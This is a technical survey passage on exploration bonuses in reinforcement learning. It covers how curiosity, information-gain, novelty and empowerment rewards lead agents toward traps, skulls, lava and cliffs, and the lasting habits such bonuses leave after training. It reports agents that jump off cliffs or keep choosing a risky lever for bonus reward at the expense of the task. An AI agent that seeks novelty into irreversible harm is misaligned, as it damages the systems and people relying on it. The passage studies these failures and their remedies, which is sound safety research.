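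An agent that is rewarded only for information avoids a trap because being trapped would stop it learning elsewhere. Once it has nothing else to learn, it has no reason to stay away. This is why BayesExp still ends up behind the lever, even though it follows the same information-seeking policy when it explores. Suppose a display beside the lever reveals ten unknown bits, one per step, for as long as the agent stays, and the agent is 99 per cent sure that the lever is a trap. Pulling the lever would give it about 0.08 bits and end its access to the display, so it reads the display first. After the tenth bit, it can learn more only from the lever, so it pulls the lever without considering the reward it would lose in the trap.

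### VIME

An exact belief assigns a probability to every possible world-model, which is unworkable when the models are neural networks. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) approximates this belief with a Bayesian neural network, which gives each weight a mean and a standard deviation instead of a fixed value. The bonus is the KL divergence from the new distribution over the weights to the old one.

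VIME was designed for robot control, where counting visits is infeasible. For one simulated walker, the state and action together consist of 26 numbers, and dividing each into just ten ranges would require a table with $10^{26}$ entries. In three simulated tasks with very rare rewards, such as driving a car out of a valley, random exploration almost never reached the goal, while VIME did significantly better.

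VIME does not recompute the agent's full beliefs after each observation. It takes a single update step, and the part of the bonus that comes from the means of the weights is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda^2}{2}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\, g_i^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the size of the step, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $i$, and $g_i$ measures how strongly the latest observation pushes on that weight. Every toss of a coin differs from a prediction of ½, so the tosses keep pushing on the weights, and the bonus can fade only if the standard deviations shrink. Exact Bayesian updating would shrink them at the right rate, but a network that treats its weights as independent might not. Wherever they stay too large, the coin continues to produce a bonus, much as it does when the bonus is based on prediction error. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

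Scaling the bonuses may also make noise rewarding again. VIME divides each divergence by the median of recent ones, so if all divergences shrink tenfold, the bonuses don't change. Houthooft and colleagues argue that the effect is the same as without scaling, because the differences between divergences vanish once the model is fully learned. Equal bonuses would indeed favour no action over another, but if a coin flip keeps changing the network twice as much as the median transition does, it keeps producing twice the typical bonus, however little the agent is still learning.

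### Disagreement among an ensemble of models

In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019) train five ordinary networks, rather than Bayesian ones, to predict the next state. Each network has different starting weights and a different random sample of the agent's data. The reward is the variance of the five predictions. The predictions are similar in familiar situations, because all five networks have had enough data, and differ in unfamiliar ones.

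After $n$ tosses of a fair coin, each network that has learned the average of its own sample predicts a number close to ½. The predictions differ only because the samples do, and their variance is about $0.25/n$, or 0.0025 after 100 tosses and 0.000025 after 10,000. Disagreement therefore shrinks at the same rate as the information gain. The agent can also compute the disagreement before acting, because the formula doesn't involve the state that actually follows.

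Pathak and colleagues expect the variance among the networks' predictions to drop once the networks have enough samples to learn the average. But a large network may memorize its sample, including the noise, and five networks that have memorized different samples will disagree about the next toss. The protection seems incomplete, since noise reduced the disagreement agent's coverage too in Hou and colleagues' car task.

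Caron and colleagues show that the choice of measure matters too. Suppose each network outputs a probability of heads. If all of them output ½, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each network's own prediction, so the expected information gain is 0. If half of the networks are certain of heads and the other half of tails, the average prediction is still ½, but each network's own prediction has an entropy of 0, so the expected gain is 1 bit. An agent rewarded for the entropy of the average prediction would receive 1 bit in both cases. In a test where one region was much noisier than the rest, this entropy peaked in the noisy region even though data were plentiful there, while the expected information gain stayed low.

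### When the bonus fades to zero

A bonus that persists can permanently distort what the agent does. Caron and colleagues prove that information gain vanishes as the agent observes more transitions, provided three conditions hold. The next state must be a fixed function of the current state and action, plus noise of constant variance. The prior must give some weight to models close to the truth, and enough data must be able to distinguish the true model from the others. As the information gain vanishes, the value of each state, including the bonus, converges to its value for the task alone.

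The fading can be slow. For one family of models, Gaussian processes, the guaranteed rate is $n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\alpha$ measures how smooth the true function is. With $\alpha = 2$, halving this bound takes 16 times as much data for four inputs and 4,096 times as much for 20. The rate is for passive sampling, and Caron and colleagues note that active exploration can sometimes improve on it.

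The proof also assumes that the agent can keep collecting data. In SURE-TRAP, the agent learns nothing about the lever by staying, so the bonus for the first pull remains constant until the agent pulls the lever, unlike the UCB bonus, which grows.

### The alarm environment

A bonus that fades at the right time may still lead the agent to the wrong experience. In their October preprint *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) test this with a machine whose alarm either rings once, after an unknown delay, or never rings. The agent assigns a probability of ½ to the alarm never ringing, and probabilities of ¼, ⅛, 1/16 and so on to it ringing at the first, second, third and later opportunities.

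At startup, the agent permanently chooses between two modes, *inspection* and *play*. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play does not reveal this, but the display keeps responding to button presses with digits and random colours, according to a rule the agent already knows. The agent can observe the alarm in both modes.

Viteri and colleagues consider one policy a better explorer than another if its history can substitute for the other's but not the reverse. The first policy's history can substitute for the second's if a procedure can turn it into a history with the same probabilities as the second's, without knowing which world is real. The procedure must work in every possible world and to any required accuracy, but the first policy may take longer to collect its data.

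By this criterion, inspection is strictly better. An inspecting agent can copy its record of the alarm and make up the random colours itself, but a playing agent cannot reconstruct the missing answer. However long the alarm has been silent, it might never ring or it might ring later, so any way of guessing is wrong at least half the time in one of these worlds.

Maximizing a count-based bonus leads the agent to skip inspection. Each observation has one of four labels, and nearly every observation has the same label when the display is off. Over 1,000 steps, an inspecting agent can earn at most about 65 from a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$, while an agent that keeps pressing a suitable button in play mode earns at least 85. Viteri and colleagues prove that every optimal policy skips inspection if the bonus runs for 64 steps or more.

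The same happens with a reward for surprise, which is a form of prediction error. The startup observation carries 2 bits of surprise in either mode, so inspection has no initial advantage. The active display then adds 1 bit every other step, for a discounted total of about 4.7 bits at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent skips inspection at every discount factor. In the noisy-TV maze, an agent could still leave the television and look for the goal later, but here an agent that skips inspection at startup can never get the answer.

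### Where information gain fails and where it succeeds

The display's known randomness adds nothing to information gain, and inspection yields 1 bit immediately. An agent that maximizes information gain over any finite number of steps, or with any discount factor below 1, therefore inspects.

The advantage disappears if the agent sums its information gain over an infinite life without discounting. Both modes then yield 2 bits, the entropy of the prior. The playing agent gains part of this information from the alarm's silence. After ten silent opportunities, it assigns a probability of only 1 in 1,025 to the alarm ringing later. Its average uncertainty goes to 0, so playing also maximizes the total, even though a later ring always remains possible.

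Some other measures of belief change fail for a different reason. Suppose one button reveals four unknown bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never the fourth. The first button yields 4 bits of information and the second 3. But if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first button earns 1.875 and the second earns 3, 1 for each bit. The agent therefore prefers the second button, which teaches it less, because that button changes its beliefs more often.

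Viteri and colleagues prove that if the list of possible worlds is finite and the prior gives each world a positive probability, a strictly better explorer always has a strictly higher total information gain. They extend the result to some infinite lists, but the alarm example shows that giving every world a positive probability is not enough by itself.

The theorem concerns undiscounted totals, but most deep learners discount. Suppose an agent can press only one of two buttons. The first reveals a bit immediately, and the second reveals that bit and another, both after ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first button is worth 1 bit and the second about 0.7, so the agent chooses the less informative one. Sometimes no option is best, as when an agent can read only one of two unknown bits and has to miss the other.

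All of these results describe the policies that score highest on an objective, which may differ from the policies that training produces. A learner may fail to find the optimum. It may also try both modes many times during training and gather information that its final policy would not. Viteri and colleagues built a score that rewards every strict improvement in exploration, but they prove that no algorithm can compute such a score in general. They disclose that AI assistants contributed throughout, including to the proofs.

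### A bonus compared with a schedule

Inq and a planner with an information bonus behave very differently at the lever, even when they expect the same information gain. An agent that gives HEAVEN-LEVER a probability of 1 per cent expects about 0.08 bits from a pull. With $\eta = 1$, Inq pulls with a probability of at least 8 per cent at every step. A planner that adds $c$ times the information gain to its reward compares a pull, worth $0.1 + 0.08c$ before normalization, with staying, worth 5. It pulls only if $c$ exceeds about 61. If the probability of heaven were 0.1 per cent, $c$ would have to exceed about 437. Cohen and colleagues prove that an asymptotically optimal agent has to pull in both cases, because its guarantee does not allow it to stay on the basis of this comparison.

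The bonus rewards discoveries that the agent cannot use, such as learning that a lever is fatal. A Bayes-optimal agent with no bonus places no value on knowledge gained inside a trap. If staying gave a reward of 0.05 instead of 0.5, a bonus weight of 5 would make the planner pull the lever, even though it is 99 per cent confident that the lever is a trap.

RARE-TRAP shows what happens when the danger is unforeseen. Suppose again that the agent looks one step ahead and expects 0.4 for a pull, and that it initially considers every probability of a trap equally likely. The table gives how many times the agent pulls before it stops, if it survives. In the last column, each pull also shows the agent a coin that it knows to be fair.

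| Bonus | $c = 1$ | $c = 10$ | $c = 1$, with coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt N$ | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Squared prediction error | 7 | 97 | Never stops |
| Information gain in bits | 5 | 59 | 5 |

When the reward is prediction error, the agent expects a squared error of $p(1-p)$ from the next pull, where $p = 1/(n+2)$ is its predicted chance of a trap after $n$ harmless pulls. The earlier count of two pulls used only $p^2$, the squared error after a harmless pull.

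If the agent still had to learn the coin's odds, the information bonus would lead it to make about a dozen pulls. A fair coin inside the trap would not make entering more attractive under this bonus, but under a prediction-error bonus the coin can attract even a planner that knows about the trap.

The entropy of the prior limits how much expected reward an exact planner will give up for information. The agent cannot expect to gain more information than this entropy over its whole life, so by its own estimate it never gives up more than $c$ times the entropy. An agent that starts with 1,000 equally likely environments has an entropy of about 10 bits. With $c = 0.1$, it will give up at most 1 unit of expected reward in total, compared with the 5 units that staying is worth. The limit depends on the agent's own beliefs, so it offers no protection from a trap the agent considers unlikely. It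 also doesn't apply to VIME's scaled bonus, which can stay the same size while the information gain shrinks towards 0.

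## Whether curious agents approach danger in experiments

The lever calculations predict that an agent with an exploration bonus accepts danger when the bonus outweighs the loss it expects. An experiment can test this only if the agent has something to lose. Researchers use the word "danger" for three kinds of loss. A *penalty* lowers the reward at one step, and the agent carries on from where it is. The *end of an episode* takes away the reward the agent would still have received in that episode, after which it starts again. An *irreversible loss* takes away all later reward, because nobody restarts the agent.

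With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that earns 0.5 per step loses about 3.3 if its episode ends ten steps early, and 5 if it never earns anything again. By the agent's estimates, the two losses are close. But an agent can learn from thousands of deaths in a simulator, while it can fall into a real trap only once.

### Dancing with skulls

The best-known observation comes from random network distillation (RND), whose bonus is high for images unlike those the agent has seen before. Burda and colleagues found that once RND agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge* had collected all the task rewards they could reliably get, the agents often kept interacting with things that could kill them. They jumped back and forth over a rolling skull, moved around between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Agents in *Pitfall!* behaved similarly.

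Burda and colleagues suggest that this may happen because dangerous states are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The effect could be large. If an agent has spent 100 steps beside the skull and 9,900 in one safe spot, a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of steps spent in a place, is about ten times as high beside the skull.

Their record of the bonus over a single episode fits this explanation. Four of the spikes they labelled coincide with the agent losing a life, and eight with it narrowly escaping an enemy. Dying could therefore earn the agent a bonus, at least while deaths were still unusual.

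Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though, because every jump over the skull makes the scene more familiar, so the bonus should fade and the agent should move on. Burda and colleagues also did not measure how often the agents behaved this way, how often they died doing it, or whether agents without a bonus did it less. Jumping over a skull repeatedly takes skill, so the behaviour shows an attraction to being near danger rather than to dying. In *Pitfall!*, where the player loses points for some collisions, the RND agent's final average score was −3, compared with 0 for the same learner without a bonus.

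When Burda and colleagues replaced RND's bonus with the error in predicting the next observation, the agent in *Montezuma's Revenge* ended up walking back and forth between two rooms, because the game's sticky actions meant it could never predict whether one more step would take it through the door. A curious agent stays wherever its bonus remains high, which may be beside a skull or in a doorway.

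### What an agent loses by dying

How much risk a curious agent takes also depends on whether its designer counts the bonuses it can earn after a death. An *episodic* intrinsic return includes only the bonuses the agent can earn before the game ends, while a *non-episodic* return also includes those it can earn in later games.

Burda and colleagues argue for the non-episodic version with the example of Alice, who is trying a tricky manoeuvre in a game to reach what may be a secret room. She will probably die, but then she only faces a dull replay from the start. An episodic learner in her place would treat everything after death as worth zero, which could make it too cautious.

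Suppose the room offers discounted bonuses worth $W$, playing safe offers $S$, and starting a new game offers $R$. An agent that succeeds with probability $p$ tries the manoeuvre if

$$pW + (1-p)R > S, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{S-R}{W-R}.$$

Suppose $W$ is 10 and $S$ is 3. An episodic agent sets $R$ to 0 and requires a 30 per cent chance of success. If a new game is worth 2.5, so that $R$ is 2.5, a non-episodic agent requires only about 7 per cent and accepts up to about a 93 per cent chance of dying. If the agent has exhausted its surroundings, so that $S$ falls below $R$, its best choice is to die at once and start again. An episodic agent has no such reason to die if its bonuses are never negative.

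Burda and colleagues count future bonuses even after a game ends, but count task rewards only up to the end of the game. If task rewards also counted after death, an agent could collect a reward near the start of the game, get itself killed and repeat this forever. Their network is trained to estimate the two returns separately, and they then add the estimates.

The lever example shows how this choice affects whether an agent will take a fatal action. Suppose an agent knows it is in SURE-TRAP, but a simulator returns it to the lever one step after each fatal pull. The agent receives a bonus of $c/\sqrt n$ for its $n$th pull. Staying earns no bonus and is worth 5 before normalization.

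| What the agent counts after a fatal pull | Value of pulling | Pulls if $c$ exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $c$ | 5 |
| Bonuses only (RND's design) | up to $4.47c$ | 1.12 |
| Bonuses and task reward | $c + 4.5$ | 0.5 |

The value in the middle row assumes that the agent pulls again after every restart. This agent has the same threshold as a planner deciding whether to enter a real trap full of unfamiliar states, because both collect fading bonuses and give up all task reward.

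The agent in the middle row holds back because it would lose task reward. Once it can get no more task reward, any positive bonus weight makes it pull. This may be why the RND agents began to play with skulls only after they had collected the rewards they knew how to get.

The measured comparison supports part of the argument. Without any task reward, non-episodic agents found more rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge* than episodic ones, and one explored 21. With the task reward added, they still found more rooms, but the gap was smaller and the average score was about the same. Burda and colleagues think the task reward probably preserved useful behaviour. They did not report deaths, so the extra rooms are only indirect evidence of bolder play. In earlier work, a pseudo-count bonus also worked much better in this game when losing a life did not end the episode.

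### When death is boring

Restarts can also make a curious agent careful. Burda and colleagues hid the end of an episode from the agents in their large-scale study of curiosity because that signal can reveal the task (under the heading "Death is not the end"). In *Breakout*, where the player keeps a ball in the air to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. A negative reward at every step would teach the agent to end the episode quickly.

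Without the signal, death is an ordinary transition back to the start of the game. The agent has seen the start many times and predicts it well, so it earns little curiosity reward there. Burda and colleagues report that their agents avoided dying for this reason, though the paper gives no death counts. In *Breakout*, the pattern of bricks grows more complicated as a game goes on, and running out of lives restores the familiar full wall.

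In another experiment, curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*. The rallies grew longer during training, until the game program reached a limit and began to cycle through background colours. Neither agent received any reward for winning or staying in the game.

This protection depends on death returning the agent to a familiar place. It would weaken if each game began somewhere new, or if the starting point had a television showing random static. A real accident gives no such protection because it doesn't send the agent back to a familiar start. A robot lying at the bottom of a cliff sees things it has never seen before, so a curiosity bonus would reward it for falling.

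Ending an agent's rewards can also make it cautious. In *Is Curiosity All You Need?*, Groth, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated humanoid robot with only a curiosity reward, always between 0 and 1, and ended each episode as soon as the robot was about to fall. The robot spent roughly the first 2,000 of 100,000 episodes learning to balance, since a longer episode gave it more time to collect reward. It began to stumble forwards and backwards only after that.

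### Deaths, damage and falls

Few studies count the harm that comes to curious agents, and fewer compare it with the harm to the same learner without a bonus. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) does both. Its own method is the opposite of curiosity: it rewards the agent for states that are likely given what it has seen so far in the episode, so the agent tries to keep its surroundings predictable. The paper compares this method with two curiosity methods, RND and ICM.

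None of these agents received a task reward in the first set of tests. In *Tetris*, the agent that avoided surprise learned to play almost perfectly and stopped losing games. The ICM and RND agents built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing rows, and their results got worse during training. In two scenes from the shooting game *Doom*, where monsters throw fireballs, the curious agents also got worse over time, while the surprise-avoiding agent learned to dodge.

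In the clearest case, a simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff jumped off it under curiosity rewards. It also jumped off a pedestal and rolled around on a treadmill, which Berseth and colleagues describe as maximizing both the variety and the number of falls. Groth's humanoid, by contrast, learned to balance first. A plausible reason is that its episodes ended early, but the two teams used different robots and learning methods, so their results don't isolate the cause.

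Berseth and colleagues then added the rewards to the task reward. In *Tetris* and the easier *Doom* scene, agents with a curiosity bonus generally performed significantly worse than agents with the task reward alone. Performing well meant avoiding lost games and fireballs, so this is direct evidence that a bonus can increase harm even when the task reward gives the agent a reason to avoid it.

They chose these environments because disruptive things happen there whatever the agent does, so failing is an easy way to see something new. They confirmed this by measuring how varied the visited states were. In *Tetris* and the two *Doom* scenes, the states RND visited were about as varied as those visited by an agent moving at random. In *Gravitar* and several other Atari games, RND's states were much more varied than the random agent's, so finding new states required skill. A curious agent has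 more reason to stay alive in such games.

Exploration sometimes reduced falls. On the treadmill, the surprise-avoiding agent did not find a good walking gait by itself. With a novelty bonus, it tried more movements, found a better gait and stayed on the treadmill longer. On the cliff and the pedestal, where it already did well, the bonus did not help further.

*ActSafe* (2024), by As, Sukhija and colleagues, measured broken safety limits instead of deaths. It compared several exploration methods over ten episodes on a simulated pendulum and a cart balancing a pole. OPAX, which goes wherever its model of the physics is most uncertain and ignores safety, repeatedly crossed the limits. So did a version of the paper's own method that was given the limits but treated its best estimate of the physics as correct. A version that allowed for errors in its model never crossed them, and on the pendulum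 it still covered the permitted states well, though it later scored lower on the task.

The danger in this experiment is a penalty that the experimenters add up, and a pendulum that swings past the limit keeps swinging. All three explorers sought out uncertainty, so comparing them shows how many violations caution prevents but not how many curiosity adds.

### A grid with fatal lava

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, counted deaths under several intrinsic rewards in a small grid world. The agent starts in a corner room and has to leave through a gap between walls and lava. To reach most of the remaining space, it must either cross a patch of ice, where its movements are random, or take a longer, more reliable route. Stepping into lava ends the episode. The agent receives no task reward, only a reward for novelty (based on visit counts), expected information gain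 or *empowerment*, a measure of the agent's control defined as the amount of information its action carries about the next state.

Three actions that reliably lead to three different states give an empowerment of about 1.6 bits. Empowerment is close to 0 on ice, where the outcome hardly depends on the action. At the lever in SURE-TRAP, an agent that knows the rules has 1 bit, because its two actions have different results, while inside the trap it has none. An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore avoids the lever. It would also avoid the lever in HEAVEN-LEVER if it had no choices in heaven.

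The first agent kept a table of states and ran for 10,000 steps, in five rounds with each reward. Mantiuk and colleagues recorded how many states it found, how often it died, and the ratio of the two. The agent seeking information gain found the most states, but it often slid into the lava while trying to learn how the ice behaved. The agent seeking empowerment never died, because it never left its starting state. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had learned that it had little control there. This gave it a better ratio of discoveries to deaths.

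The slides into lava are surprising, because an information-gain bonus should fade as the agent learns the odds of a purely random outcome. If a step on the ice has two equally likely outcomes, the formula that Mantiuk and colleagues use gives an expected gain of only about 0.00007 bits after 100 tries. But their agent had no task reward and always took the action with the highest value, so even a tiny gain could determine where it went. This is the earlier case in which staying at the lever is worth nothing, so any bonus weight is enough to make the agent leave.

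Their second agent, Dreamer, learns a world model from images and ran for a million steps. Empowerment now led it to explore the whole corner room, but it still didn't get through the gap. Combining the rewards helped less than before.

Dreamer could not compute the expected gain for every possible outcome, so its "information gain" reward was the KL divergence between the state it inferred after seeing an image and the state it had predicted. This reward never fades for random outcomes, so it behaves like prediction error. In separate grids with randomly moving walls, the agent fixated on the walls and seldom reached the goal. These poor results are therefore weak evidence about information gain in the strict sense.

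The table agent's results rank the intrinsic rewards against one another. They include no agent that moves at random or pursues a task, so they don't show how many deaths curiosity causes.

### What restarts hide

| Study | What counts as danger | What follows | Harm reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burda and colleagues (RND) | Lost lives, end of the game | Play continues or a new game starts | None |
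| Burda and colleagues (curiosity alone) | End of the game, hidden from the agent | New game | None |
| Groth and colleagues | Being about to fall | New episode | Only indirectly, through balance and walking |
| Berseth and colleagues | Lost games, fireballs, falls | Further play or a new episode | Deaths, damage, falls |
| As and colleagues | Crossing a limit | A penalty | Total penalty |
| Mantiuk and colleagues | Lava | New episode | Deaths |

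None of these experiments contains an irreversible loss. Mantiuk and colleagues call the penalty for lava irreversible, but they could count many deaths per run only because the agent came back after each one.

In his thesis, Leike made the general objection that an agent playing an Atari game has little incentive to explore carefully, because it can play again after losing. From its point of view, losing only moves it back to the start. A robot that drives off a cliff, by contrast, may be damaged beyond repair and learn nothing from the fall. Leike adds that an agent has to avoid some mistakes without a single training example, whereas the learners of his day found out about bad states only by visiting them.

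Restarts matter even more in deep reinforcement learning because training runs are so long. A standard RND run lasts 1.97 billion frames, and episodes are capped at 18,000 frames, so the agent plays at least 109,000 episodes. In RARE-TRAP with restarts, an agent could pull the lever 5,000 times, die about five times and estimate the odds of dying fairly well. Without restarts, fewer than 1 in 100 agents would survive that many pulls, and the survivors would have seen no sign of danger.

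*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a test suite for learning without resets, expresses this difference as a formula. If $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of entering an irreversible state at step $t$, an agent that nobody resets is still safe after $t$ steps with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon_0)(1-\varepsilon_1)\cdots(1-\varepsilon_{t-1}),$$

while a reset every $T$ steps limits the risk to what can build up within $T$ steps. The paper concludes that agents without resets inevitably end up stuck if they cannot avoid the hazards completely. This is too strong if the risk fades fast enough. In RARE-TRAP, an agent with a bonus of $1/\sqrt N$ stops after 100 pulls, and 90 per cent of such agents escape the trap for good. For a UCB agent, whose pulls never end, the conclusion holds.

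Tests with restarts can make an agent look more or less reckless than it would be without them. A non-episodic learner may take risks because dying only returns it to the start of the game, and would take fewer if it knew that death was final. But an agent that avoids death only because the start of the game is boring would lose that reason in a world without restarts, so its safety record in *Breakout* is no evidence of how it would behave near a real trap.

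Some existing environments come closer. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), a simulated arm can knock a puck out of its own reach, and two running robots can jump off a cliff. The episode doesn't end when this happens, so the agent stays stuck until it calls for an outside reset. *Leave no Trace* uses these tasks to test a second policy that learns to undo what the first has done. It doesn't test curiosity, but an experimenter could add an exploration bonus and count how often the agent calls for a reset.

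Irreversible losses are harder to count than deaths in a game because no signal marks them. One automatic method looks for events that would look wrong if the recording were played backwards, such as an object falling off a table. According to *REVERSAL-BENCH*, this method cannot distinguish a robot at rest from one that is permanently stuck, because both look the same in either direction. The test suite therefore uses a simulator to check whether the agent could still return to an earlier state.

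## Whether the drive to explore outlasts training

The agents that played with skulls or slid into lava were still earning bonuses at the time. Developers normally stop training a deep reinforcement learner before they deploy it. After that, the network's weights stay fixed and the agent earns no more bonuses. A universal agent, by contrast, revises its beliefs for as long as it acts, and the Try Everything lemma covers its whole life.

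However, ending the bonus does not undo what the agent learned while earning it. Some agents also keep learning after release, or explore during a long task because they learned to do so in training.

### What the bonus leaves behind

An agent that chooses actions by their estimated values may keep estimates that contain old bonuses. Suppose an agent in RARE-TRAP stores one number for the lever, the average of everything its pulls have earned, including a bonus of $1/\sqrt k$ for the $k$th pull. After $N$ harmless pulls, this number is about

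$$0.4 + \frac{2}{\sqrt N} - \frac{1.46}{N}.$$

The large early bonuses stay in the average, so the agent needs about 370 pulls before that average falls below 0.5, the reward for staying. An agent that adds only the current bonus to its average task reward stops after 100 pulls. The extra pulls raise the chance of ending in the trap from 10 to 31 per cent.

If the developer ends training after 200 pulls, the stored number is still 0.53 and can no longer fall. The agent then pulls at every step until it lands in the trap, even though it no longer receives a bonus. An agent that kept learning would be safer in this case.

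Many deep learners have a policy network that outputs action probabilities directly. A bonus makes the actions that earned it more probable, and they stay more probable when training ends. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) shows how strong this habit can become, though its bonus was for using tools rather than for novelty. Its model, which reasons about images, used a tool in about 20 per cent of its attempts at the start of training and in every attempt by the end, for only marginal gains.

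Whether a novelty bonus creates a lasting habit probably depends on when its count of visits resets. If the count covers all of training, the agent stops getting a bonus for a place once it knows that place, and further training can weaken the habit of going there. If the count resets every episode, the agent keeps getting the bonus for the same general behaviour, which is to look for whatever it has not yet seen in that episode. A policy with fixed weights can do this even in places it has never visited.

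Random sampling can also keep a trained agent exploring. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that exploration in language-model training comes mainly from randomly sampling the next token, a word or piece of a word. A developer may let the finished policy sample in the same way. If the policy gives the lever in SURE-TRAP a probability of 0.1 per cent at each step, the agent has a 63 per cent chance of pulling it within 1,000 steps. Always taking the most probable action would remove this risk as long as that action is to stay.

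### Separate values for the task and for exploration

One way to keep old bonuses out of the task values is to learn two sets of values. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, train $Q$ on the task reward alone and $U$ on the exploration reward alone. The agent combines them only when it picks an action, by choosing the one with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,U(s,a).$$

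If an agent learns separate values for the bonus and the task reward, setting the bonus weight $c$ to 0 turns exploration off at once. In an agent with a single combined value, changing $c$ affects only future rewards.

Morere and Ramos compared an agent that kept separate values for reward and exploration with one that combined them. Both were tested on small problems with the same learning rule and the same exploration reward, which was 0 for trying an action in a state for the first time and −1 for repeating it. Any exploration reward left in the combined values was therefore a penalty from earlier repetitions. In *Cliff Walking*, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for falling off a cliff, which sends it back to the start. Morere and Ramos stopped both exploration and learning after 30 episodes. The agent with separate values continued to do well, but the returns of the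 agent with combined values collapsed.

In their second problem, a taxi has to pick up a passenger and drive to a destination. Exploration stopped once the agent had passed five test episodes in a row. Both designs reached this target in nine runs out of ten, taking an average of 111 episodes with separate values and 242 with combined values. Afterwards, the average return was 0.08 with separate values and −33.26 with combined values. A wrong pick-up or drop-off reduces the return by 0.1, so −33.26 corresponds to more than 330 mistakes per episode. Returns varied widely in both groups.

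Separate values improve the final policy, but they do not make training safer, because $U$ still draws the agent towards unfamiliar actions. On a real robot, both sets of values control the same machine, so an accurate $Q$ is of no use if exploration wrecks it.

### Limiting how much task reward the bonus may cost

A bonus can also reduce performance while it is still active. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) show this on a small map in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*. A goal at the top gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. Along a corridor at the bottom, dots appear in new random places in each episode, so they keep producing a bonus under random network distillation (RND). The RND agent pursued the dots and earned less task reward than an agent with no bonus.

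The general problem is that the policy with the highest sum of task reward and bonus need not have the highest task reward. Chen and colleagues therefore add a constraint. The agent should maximize the sum, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task alone. Nobody knows that maximum in advance, so their method, EIPO, estimates it by training a second policy on task reward only. The mixed policy trains on

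$$(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{bonus}}.$$

After each round of training for the mixed policy, the program compares the task rewards of the two policies. If the mixed policy earns less, $\alpha$ goes up, which reduces the bonus's weight. If it earns more, $\alpha$ goes down. The two policies share part of their network, and each learns partly from data the other collected, which works only while they behave similarly.

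At the lever, this would stop an agent that a coin flip had attracted. Suppose each pull in RARE-TRAP shows a coin that yields a permanent prediction-error bonus of 0.25. The agent pulls as long as

$$0.4(1+\alpha) + 0.25 > 0.5(1+\alpha), \quad\text{that is, as long as } \alpha < 1.5.$$

Because pulling the lever earns 0.1 less than staying, $\alpha$ keeps rising until it passes 1.5 and the agent stops pulling. Every pull before then carries the usual risk. If staying and pulling both earned nothing, the two policies would have equal task rewards, and the constraint would not restrain the bonus.

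Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, running each method at least five times per game. They estimated the probability that one method scores higher than another.

| Comparison | Probability that the first scores higher |
|---|---|
| RND against no bonus | 0.49 |
| EIPO with RND against no bonus | 0.65 |
| EIPO with RND against RND with a fading weight | 0.59 |

The first result agrees with Ali Taïga and colleagues' finding that bonuses help in some games and hurt in others. On the games where RND beat the agent without a bonus, EIPO did about as well as the best version of RND, so its gains did not come from giving up useful exploration. The gains were less consistent when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module.

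They also tested a simpler design that trains one policy on both rewards and another on the task reward alone, and penalizes differences between the two. Measured against the agent with no bonus, it did no better overall than RND, and it failed on the games where RND helped most. So training two policies is not enough by itself, and comparing their task rewards seems to matter more.

The simplest remedy is to fade the bonus's weight, but the schedule determines how much danger the agent meets before the bonus disappears. With the coin at the lever, the agent pulls while $c$ is above 0.4. If $c$ falls evenly from 1 to 0 over 1,000 steps, the agent pulls about 600 times and has a 45 per cent chance of ending in the trap. If the decline takes 10,000 steps, the chance is over 99 per cent. A fixed schedule can also end exploration too soon. In the game *Carnival*, the score jumped after EIPO lowered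 $\alpha$ late in training, which gave the bonus more influence.

### Bonuses in the training of language models

Since 2025, several teams have added exploration bonuses to the reinforcement learning of language models. In the most common set-up, a program rewards the model if its final answer is correct. A popular training method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those scoring above the group's average more probable. Models trained this way tend to settle early on a few ways of reasoning, which a bonus is meant to prevent.

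In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a model for answers it considered improbable. The bonus is the average negative log probability that the model gave to the answer's tokens. They first tried counting similar answers, but their program put most answers into the same few groups, so the counts carried little information.

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made counting feasible by adapting Lobel and colleagues' coin-flip network. A second copy of the language model processes each answer, and at each token the network uses that copy's internal state to estimate how often similar text has occurred.

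Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, train agents to act over several turns in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. An agent loses a fortieth of the reward for success whenever it receives an observation it has already seen in the same episode.

| Work | One episode | Result without the bonus | Result with it |
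|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | One answer to a maths question | 48.2% correct | 50.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | One answer to a maths question | 40.5% correct | 42.2% |
| Dupty and colleagues, ALFWorld | At most 50 actions | 90.6% of tasks completed | 94.0% |
| Dupty and colleagues, WebShop | At most 15 actions | 67.1% of tasks completed | 78.3% |

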